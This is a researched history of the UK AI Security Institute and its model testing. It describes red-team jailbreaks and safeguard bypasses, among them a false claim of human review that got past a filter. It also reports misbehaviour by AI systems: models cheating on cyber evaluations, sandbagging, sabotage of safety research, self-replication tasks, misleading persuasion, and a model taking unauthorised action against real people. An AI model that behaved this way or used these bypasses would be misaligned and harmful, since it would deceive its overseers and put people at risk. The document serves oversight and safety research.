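# How the UK AI Safety Institute grew and became the AI Security Institute

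## Setting up the institute, 2023 to 2024

The AI Security Institute is a research body inside the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its staff test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, sometimes before their public release, and study the harm such models could do. It began as a taskforce in April 2023, and in June the department still employed only one specialist in advanced AI. Ministers launched the institute as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it has had its present name since 14 February 2025.

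A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2023 that meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge volumes of text and can answer questions and write computer code. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer or whether it refuses to help a user do so. State capacity is a government's ability to do what it sets out to do, and it depends on staff, money, information, authority and organisation. In the spring of 2023 the British government could create and fund an organisation, but it lacked the staff, and a handful of companies, most of them American, held the information.

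*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, observed that most tests of advanced models took place inside the firms that built them, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It added that only governments could test for threats to national security, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge, and that ministers could not make effective rules for a technology they did not understand. Some doubted that a government could acquire the skill at all. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that "there's no one in the government who could get it right". The Frontier AI Taskforce quoted him in its first progress report (2023) and started hiring in response.

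### From taskforce to institute

The UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (24 April 2023) announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with a largely economic job. (A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model.) The taskforce was to build up "sovereign" British capability, spend on infrastructure and public procurement, and start pilots in public services within six months. The press release presented safety mainly as a way to win the trust of businesses and the public.

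The emphasis soon shifted towards safety. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by asking why they had signed a statement comparing the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and got each to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release. On 18 June the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the chair and described safety research as a key focus for the months before an international summit that autumn. In September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, the government turned the taskforce's research team into a permanent institute. The department kept the other two parts of the old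 mission, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British capability.

The founding paper gave the institute the jobs of evaluating advanced models, doing safety research and passing information between companies, governments and the public. The institute is not a regulator and is not responsible for decisions to release models. Ministers later planned to put it on a statutory footing, with powers set out in an act of Parliament, but have not done so.

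The £100 million that commentators often quote as the institute's budget was the start-up funding for the whole taskforce, including the economic work that stayed in the department. The UK government promised the institute an annual amount equal to the taskforce's 2024–25 funding until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, ranked the institute as the best-funded body of its kind. Its American counterpart had $10 million for 2024–25.

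### Hiring researchers into a ministry

The chair, Ian Hogarth, came from outside government. He had founded the concert-listing company Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and had co-written an annual report on the state of AI since 2018. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers modelled this arrangement on the COVID-19 Vaccine Taskforce so that he could make decisions quickly. They chose a government insider, Oliver Ilott, as director. He had run the prime minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team.

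The Frontier AI Taskforce, which Hogarth called a start-up inside government, was legally part of the department. Its spending went through the usual Treasury controls, and the department's top civil servant was accountable for the money. It stood out for its fast hiring and the prime minister's attention. The Centre for Future Generations credited Sunak's support for much of its speed.

The first researchers joined on flexible terms. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping a post at Oxford, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research before the summit. Outside groups filled gaps, including ARC Evals, a non-profit that had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and the security firm Trail of Bits. Senior people from AI companies followed. Jade Leung, who had led work on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI, joined in October 2023 and later became chief technology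 officer. In February 2024, Hogarth's third progress report, *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024), announced the recruitment of Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford. A potential recruit had told Hogarth the previous July that he might never get someone like Irving. The report also announced that Krueger was returning to academia and that Rumman Chowdhury, named as a research director in October, would not continue in that role.

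Hogarth measured progress by adding up the years each researcher had spent in frontier AI. The second report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) and the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) give the remaining figures.

| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of experience | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| September 2023 | not stated | over 50 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
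| October 2023 | not stated | 150 | Frontier AI Taskforce |
| Early 2024 | 23 | 168 | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not stated | AI Safety Institute |

Combined experience is a crude measure because it rises with every hire and doesn't describe the work, though it does show that the team included more than recent graduates. Nearly all of the growth in experience came before the summit. The target for the end of 2024 was 50 to 60 technical researchers, but there is no published count to compare with it. *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung's November 2024 account, gave no headcount.

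Pay was the main obstacle to recruitment. The Frontier AI Taskforce admitted that it could not match company salaries and said it would "compete on mission". Perrigo's TIME profile *Jade Leung* (2024) reported that Leung took a big pay cut to join. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) later reported that staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many had given up packages worth millions of dollars. That ceiling is high for the civil service. The pitch to recruits was a period of public service, with work that no company could offer.

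Hiring from the industry also meant that people with ties to AI companies would test those companies' products. Hogarth had invested early in Anthropic. The terms of his appointment required him to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them, and he sold his Anthropic stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, according to an estimate in The New York Times in May 2026. Other appointees had to follow the department's ordinary conflict-of-interest policy and the standard government rules on jobs taken after leaving.

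### How the institute tests a model

The institute uses several methods because each measures something different. Researchers use automated sets of hundreds of questions to get a quick reading of what a model knows. In red teaming, experts on a particular threat work through scenarios with the model and try to break its safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop it from helping with harmful requests. This shows what a skilled and determined person can get out of the model. In a human uplift study, which resembles a medical trial, researchers give some participants, such as novices or computer science students, access to an AI model and measure whether they do better at a potentially harmful task than people with existing tools such as a search engine. Uplift studies come closest to measuring how much danger a model adds, which is what ministers care about, but they need far more people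 and time than a question set.

The AI Safety Institute published its first results in May 2024, from tests run in April on five models already in public use. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* identifies the models only by colour, so readers cannot tell which company's model did badly.

The testers measured cyber skills with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must solve a security problem to reach a hidden piece of text. They took 83 public exercises for high-school students and 12 for university students, and wrote 10 private ones whose answers could not have been in any model's training data. Each model had three attempts, with tools for running code. The best solved more than half of the school exercises but made little progress on the university ones. Scores on the private exercises were comparable, so leaked answers probably do not explain the results.

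The chemistry and biology test had more than 600 private questions, which models answered in free text. Human experts answered some of the same questions, with web search and up to an hour for each. Most models did about as well as the experts, but the comparison relied on a small number of people: two experts for basic biology, three each for advanced chemistry and laboratory automation, and eleven who shared the advanced biology questions. An automated grader marked the models' answers. It almost never passed an answer that human graders had failed, but it often disagreed with them over what counted as partly right. The questions tested knowledge, which is only one part of making a weapon.

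To test autonomous systems, the institute gave models software jobs and sorted them by how long a human expert would need. The two strongest models completed between 20% and 40% of the jobs that would take a person less than an hour. No model completed any of the long jobs, some of which would take a person up to 20 hours. Models often planned well, then failed to check their work or correct early mistakes. But The New York Times reported that in the spring of 2026 the institute found models completing a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled hacker 20 hours.

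The developers' models did worst on the safeguards test. Testers asked harmful questions plainly and then with a simple attack, such as wrapping the question in a standard template. Without an attack, most models usually refused, although one complied with up to 28% of the private questions. Under attack, every model the institute reported on complied with almost every question at least once in five tries. The attacked models also answered harmless questions on similar subjects with no substantial loss of accuracy, which suggests that their harmful answers were usable too.

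The institute ran these tests on Inspect, its own software for building and running evaluations, and in May 2024 it released Inspect free for anyone to use or adapt. By November, according to Ilott and Leung, other governments and some leading developers had adopted it. The institute also added dozens of ready-made evaluations. Groups that share a tool can repeat each other's tests, which they cannot do with a company's private test suite.

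Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorses a particular model as safe. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but testers may miss one because they prompted the model badly or ran out of time. Users also do things with a model that no tester thought of. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, added in *Safety first?* (2024) that developers keep changing their models after release, and that testing a model reveals little about the safety of the many products built on it.

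### Getting hold of unreleased models

The institute needed a developer's consent to test a model before its release, and Sunak's agreement with the three companies had left the terms vague. According to TIME, the government first asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone who has them run it independently. The companies refused, and officials dropped the request after realising that they could do the tests they wanted through a chat interface. The companies did agree not to keep logs of the institute's tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves. Researchers feared that a company could otherwise watch the tests and train its model to pass them.

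The Bletchley summit brought in more participants but settled little else. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from 2 November, lists ten governments, the European Union and companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. They recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models before and after release. The statement does not explicitly require companies to hand over models, and it sets no deadline or minimum depth of access.

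In February 2024 Hogarth reported that testing before release had begun. China Daily, relaying a Financial Times report, quoted a government spokesperson who said that ministers "would expect" companies to act before launch on any risks the tests found, but there was no penalty for companies that didn't. In May the Ada Lovelace Institute, relying on press reports, complained that three of the four major developers, which it did not name, had failed to give the AI Safety Institute the access it had asked for. Other evidence is consistent with a slow start. In June, when Anthropic disclosed that it had shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute* (Hersey, 2024) reported that the institute was understood to have received models only from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, and TIME confirmed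 that it had tested at least three frontier models before their public launch: Google's Gemini Ultra, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The fullest public account of a pre-deployment test came from a joint exercise with the US AI Safety Institute, under an agreement the two governments signed in April 2024. Both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and gave Anthropic their findings first. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the US institute's parent agency, compares the model with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. In the British tests, it solved 36% of "apprentice" level cyber exercises, against 29% for the best of the other models. It scored 66% on software engineering, against 64%, and 47% on general reasoning, against 35%. In the US tests, it solved 32.5% of 40 public cyber exercises,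 against 35% for the best of the other models. Both teams got past the model's safeguards, and the British team did so routinely.

NIST called the findings preliminary because the testers had limited time, and warned that the smaller differences might be noise. The British institute withheld its biology results. In December, NIST (2024) published the two institutes' report on o1. It is harder to establish whether developers changed anything because of the year's tests. TIME noted that the British institute often keeps its results and the companies' responses private for security and intellectual property reasons.

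## The change of name in February 2025 and the work that followed

Two months after the institute published its tests of o1, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Rishi Sunak's in July 2024, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after an international AI summit in Paris ended. The government said in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

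A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, partly on ways to stop people from using AI to make sexual images of children. The Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory would help assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and military uses. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed. Britain would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. He assured companies that the tests were not a barrier to market access.

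The press release also said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later, Kyle explained in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that his department dealt with those subjects elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to help organisations adopt AI responsibly.

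On the same day as the Munich speech, the government published an agreement with Anthropic, the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Kyle and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, had signed it on 13 February. A different unit of the institute's department had negotiated the agreement, which concerned the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, in public services and scientific research. Amodei said that Anthropic would also keep working with the institute on evaluations.

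### Arguments over the new name

Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said its focus had been on security from the start. The subjects of the tests published in May 2024 support their accounts. Kyle also continued to warn about losing control of AI, telling the Munich audience that losing oversight of advanced systems would be catastrophic. Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that some risks might come "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them.

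Much of the press thought the government had dropped safety to please Washington. Meyer (2025) made the fullest case in Fortune's *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*. Britain had just joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive AI. *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that 60 countries had endorsed the declaration. The US vice-president, JD Vance, had told the summit that he was there to talk about opportunity, not safety. Meyer also had evidence that the institute's remit had shrunk. Sunak's government had asked it to study how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in emergency services, and the institute had invited grant applications on both. Meyer added that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI escaping human control.

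Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* tied the change to Labour's hopes that AI would drive economic growth. Kyle partly supported this reading when he described the changes as a way to "unleash AI and grow the economy". The evidence that he was following Washington is weaker because it rests on timing. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) pointed out that the US government also renamed its safety institute, but that happened in June, four months after Britain's change.

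Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Meyer that the government had promised to use the institute to tackle harms to people and society. He said it was unclear whether there was still a plan to address them.

Heidy Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the turn towards defence. AI companies had recently announced plans to use their models in national security. Khlaaf argued that these models have security flaws and that adversaries can extract sensitive data used to train them. She welcomed signs that the AI Security Institute might investigate, but warned that superficial checks could clear such systems before they were ready. She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

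### Research before and after

Meyer's suggestion about loss of control was wrong. In 2024 the institute began to sketch "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting, for more advanced models, and it did much more after the renaming. The AI Security Institute's *Blog* lists work in 2025 on measuring whether models can copy themselves, supervising models that may not share their users' goals, and detecting models that hide their abilities. It also has new entries on crime, including AI-generated images of child abuse and, in early 2026, fraud.

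Bias is harder to judge because the institute had published so little on it. No title or summary on its blog mentions bias or discrimination, before or after February 2025. The blog is an incomplete record, but the government seems to have withdrawn a promise rather than closed a programme. Birtwistle's complaint still stands, since it was about the promise. Funding for research on wider social risks continued. The institute had opened a grant scheme for "systemic" safety in October 2024, with up to £200,000 for each project, and it announced 20 awards in April 2025.

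Khlaaf's objection can't be settled from published work, because much of the work with defence and intelligence bodies is secret.

The largest new commitment was to alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. On 30 July 2025 the UK government announced the Alignment Project, backed by more than £15 million (*AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon's cloud business offered computing credits worth up to £5 million. The partners included Canada's AI safety institute, philanthropic funders and Anthropic.

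More than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries. In February 2026 the institute chose 60 projects, as it reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. One group of economists is studying which rules and incentives would keep an AI system under control, and two Stanford researchers are trying to make the outcome of training more predictable. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI had given £5.6 million. A company whose models the institute tests was therefore paying for about a fifth of its main grant programme, which left the institute less insulated than Khlaaf had asked for.

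### The persuasion study

The institute also continued to study how AI might manipulate public opinion, one of the subjects Meyer thought it had abandoned. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues at the institute and several universities, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. It reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. At least the last experiment took place after the renaming, because it used a version of GPT-4o dated 27 March 2025.

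Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word text by the same model. Roughly 40% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

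The researchers then looked for what made a model persuasive. Larger models were more persuasive, with a gain of 1.6 points for a tenfold increase in the computing power used for training. The later stages of training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. In another test, the researchers had open models draft at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 and made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which had caused much of the public worry, added less than half a point.

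Telling a model to use facts and evidence was the most persuasive strategy, shifting opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Those facts were often wrong. Under this instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under others. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining all the most effective methods would shift opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who were initially opposed, but that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

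These are large effects, but the participants were paid to take part. The institute noted in its summary, *How do AI models persuade?*, that it is unclear how many people would choose to have long political conversations with a chatbot. The finding about small models is the most relevant to security, because a hostile group could run such a model on a laptop without any company's safeguards.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

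Two weeks later the institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overall account of two years of testing, covering more than 30 models. The report combines automated question sets, longer practical tasks, attacks by experts and studies of human users. For most tests, the researchers ran each task ten times on each model and averaged the results.

| Measure | Earlier result | 2025 result |
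|---|---|---|
| Success on "apprentice" level cyber tasks | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% |
| Success on 11 tasks related to self-replication | under 5% (early 2023) | over 60% |
| Expert time needed to break safeguards against biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |

The last row compares two models released six months apart, but other models remained easy to break. The institute found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. Better defences came from the effort companies put into them, and more capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

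The institute measured the length of cyber security tasks by the time a human expert would need to complete them. It estimated that the length of task a model could complete with a 50% chance of success was doubling about every eight months. The trend has since sped up, according to a blog post from May 2026. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, but models still struggled with attacks that required success at several stages.

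For biology, the testers wrote more than 280 open questions and gave them to people with doctorates, who scored 38%. The best models beat that score by up to 60%. In a separate study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus. Those with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet, with a wide margin of error from 2.8 to 7.9 times. The institute checked some of the model-written instructions in a laboratory, which makes this stronger evidence than the question sets of 2024.

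The self-replication tasks were simplified versions of steps a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing an identity check. Models did worst at the later steps. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. It found no spontaneous cases, but its monitor could only detect sandbagging that was evident in a model's written output.

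A chapter on society covers political persuasion, emotional dependence and the use of AI in critical sectors such as finance. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Another study found that chatbots and ordinary web searches improved people's political knowledge about equally. The institute said it looks for social effects closely linked to what models can do and leaves out more diffuse economic or environmental ones. There is no section on bias. So the social remit had narrowed, but it had not disappeared, contrary to what early press reports suggested.

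The institute again withheld the names of models and developers. It also warned that it might be underestimating what models can do, since it often could not retrain them and did not always build the best tools around them.

### Staff, money and company agreements

The AI Security Institute's *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff, up from over 30 in May 2024, and funding of £66 million a year. It also lists priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. That figure is the value of national facilities shared with other researchers, and is not part of the institute's budget. In December 2025 the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) described the institute's testing team as the largest in any government-backed AI body.

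Adam Beaumont, who became the institute's director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025) wrote that the institute had moved to "a clearer, more focused remit", which is hard to reconcile with Kyle's insistence that nothing would change. He also described exercises with national security officials to prepare for new AI capabilities.

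By the end of the year the government had signed broad agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere, all of which included commitments to work with the institute. A research partnership with Google DeepMind added shared data and joint publications, but the testing of companies' models remained voluntary.

Some companies now gave testers much more than the chat interface of 2023. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic described giving both governments' testers early versions of its safeguards, models with the protections removed, and the scores its filters assigned to each message. The testers got past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. They also built a universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards. Anthropic credited the British and American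 teams together, so the British share is unknown.

### Testing GPT-5's safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with several layers of protection against biological misuse, which it described in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. A fast filter picked out conversations about biology and passed them to a second model, which judged whether an answer was safe to show. OpenAI also banned users who kept trying to get dangerous information.

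The institute had started attacking these protections in May, while OpenAI was still building them. OpenAI supplied prototypes, its internal rules on biological content and a version of the model with some safeguards removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations and switch off individual layers of protection. The two teams met about once a week. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testing began again.

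The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. In some product settings, harmful material could pass in or out without triggering the filters, so OpenAI changed the configuration. OpenAI also used the institute's universal jailbreaks to measure and improve its monitors, and fixed faults in how it enforced bans.

Several attacks overcame the model's own refusals, but the monitor flagged the answers. One attack got past every layer. OpenAI wrote on the day of release that this jailbreak "is being patched", and that anyone developing it in practice would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. FAR.AI, a research group that spent 80 hours attacking the same model, found no attack that beat all the layers and still produced good answers. The institute had months to work and inside information, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

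A 2026 article for CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, claimed that OpenAI had fixed all of the weaknesses before releasing GPT-5, but what OpenAI wrote on release day contradicts this. The article also said the weaknesses would have let users develop biological weapons, which goes further than OpenAI's account, and the testers had help that real attackers lack.

Nearly all the public evidence about these fixes comes from OpenAI, which reported the institute's view that the full set of safeguards had become substantially stronger during the work. The institute's post, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirmed that the institute had received in-depth access and referred readers to the companies for details.

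## Access to unreleased models in 2026

In April 2026 the institute was reportedly the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at hacking. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and shared it only with selected partners. The institute published its test results on 13 April. By late September Anthropic had released a newer Mythos model without showing it to the institute first, and the White House had asked American companies to let US officials test new models before the British did.

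### Testing Mythos Preview

The institute ran two kinds of hacking test. The first used capture-the-flag exercises, as in 2024, but added much harder ones. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Each exercise tests a single skill, but an intruder in a real network has to complete dozens of steps in sequence. The institute therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. In a range called The Last Ones, the model has to take over a small company's network, which takes 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. The institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average.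 The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit, so it would probably have scored higher with more tokens.

In other ways the test was easier than a real attack. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, which lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had a way in, but the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model failed to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary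 office part of that network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

A month later the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that it solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each time, luck could explain part of the rise from three to six on The Last Ones. The first success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress. According to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute announced in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason for caution.

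Anthropic also gave the institute early versions of Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7. The institute tested whether the models would sabotage safety research in simulations of work inside an AI company. Secret sabotage could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

### Export controls and the White House

On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two forms of one model. Fable has stronger safeguards in biology and cyber security. Gold reported for CNN, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that Anthropic withdrew both. The directive cut off foreign users in general. It lasted until 30 June, although The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gives July as the date for Fable 5. Any interruption to the institute's work was short, because by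 July it was running the tests in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

Two weeks after the directive, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners, and OpenAI agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Both Axios and CNN relied on an unnamed source.

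Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order promising a voluntary process in which companies would share models with the government 30 days before a wider release. The order said the process would not become a licensing regime. But OpenAI executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. CNBC later reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the most restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. These measures gave the White House a say in whether American companies shared models with anyone abroad, though none singled out the institute.

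### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The Financial Times then reported that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before launch. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, called it the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. According to Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the newspaper's anonymous sources were people familiar with the matter, who described concern in the institute and elsewhere in government. The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, later publicly acknowledged the lack of access.

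Anthropic had outside help with its tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for the two models cites work by METR, an American research group, on how far the model could speed up AI research. Fable 5.1 was on general release, so the institute could use it like any other customer. But Fable's safeguards block many requests about hacking and biology, the subjects the institute most wanted to test.

Anthropic did not explain the decision. In its launch announcement, it said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad. British officials told the Financial Times anonymously that they feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies and thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration.

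The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with the company, and pointed out that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release at about the same time. The EU's cyber security agency was in a similar position. It began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but still had no access to Mythos 5.1.

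On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. It covered three models launched two days earlier: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

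A senior US official told Politico that the aim was to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the developers were "American companies" and that the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. The institute's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if US officials had already tested the model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) noted that a British official had confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Neither official was named. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

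The American reason makes sense for a model like Mythos. A government that learns of a new hacking ability before others do has time to repair its own systems, and every extra organisation with access makes a leak more likely. But that reason doesn't explain why an allied government's testers should wait until after a public launch, when anyone can buy the model.

Outside commentators offered broader explanations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of testers that depends on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, a US lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, though the official quoted by Politico did not mention speech.

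### The reversal and the models that followed

The request lasted less than three weeks after it became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, and that American developers could again give the institute early access. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story in the Straits Times, described the change as a softer American stance on international work on AI safety. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

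The British government confirmed the news the next day. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access, and that he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models. The Telegraph said Narayan had lobbied for the change. He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together.

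When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported both remarks. The confirmation came from Britain alone, and Narayan described no commitment that would bind the White House next time.

The institute did get early access to OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the launch, and OpenAI switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the tests. The testers used a new cyber range called Zero Energy, which had taken five months to design, build and secure. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design.

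Zero Energy had stronger security than The Last Ones, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in, so the models had to find their own. The results below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and the AI Security Institute (2026), *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*.

| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
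|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier ranges. De Zoete wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The institute said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber ability on the company's scale.

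The Zero Energy results show why special access matters. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that these results do not reflect how the models behave in public use, where their safeguards are on. A tester with only the public version would have measured the model's ability and its safeguards together, and could not have said how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it or broke its safeguards.

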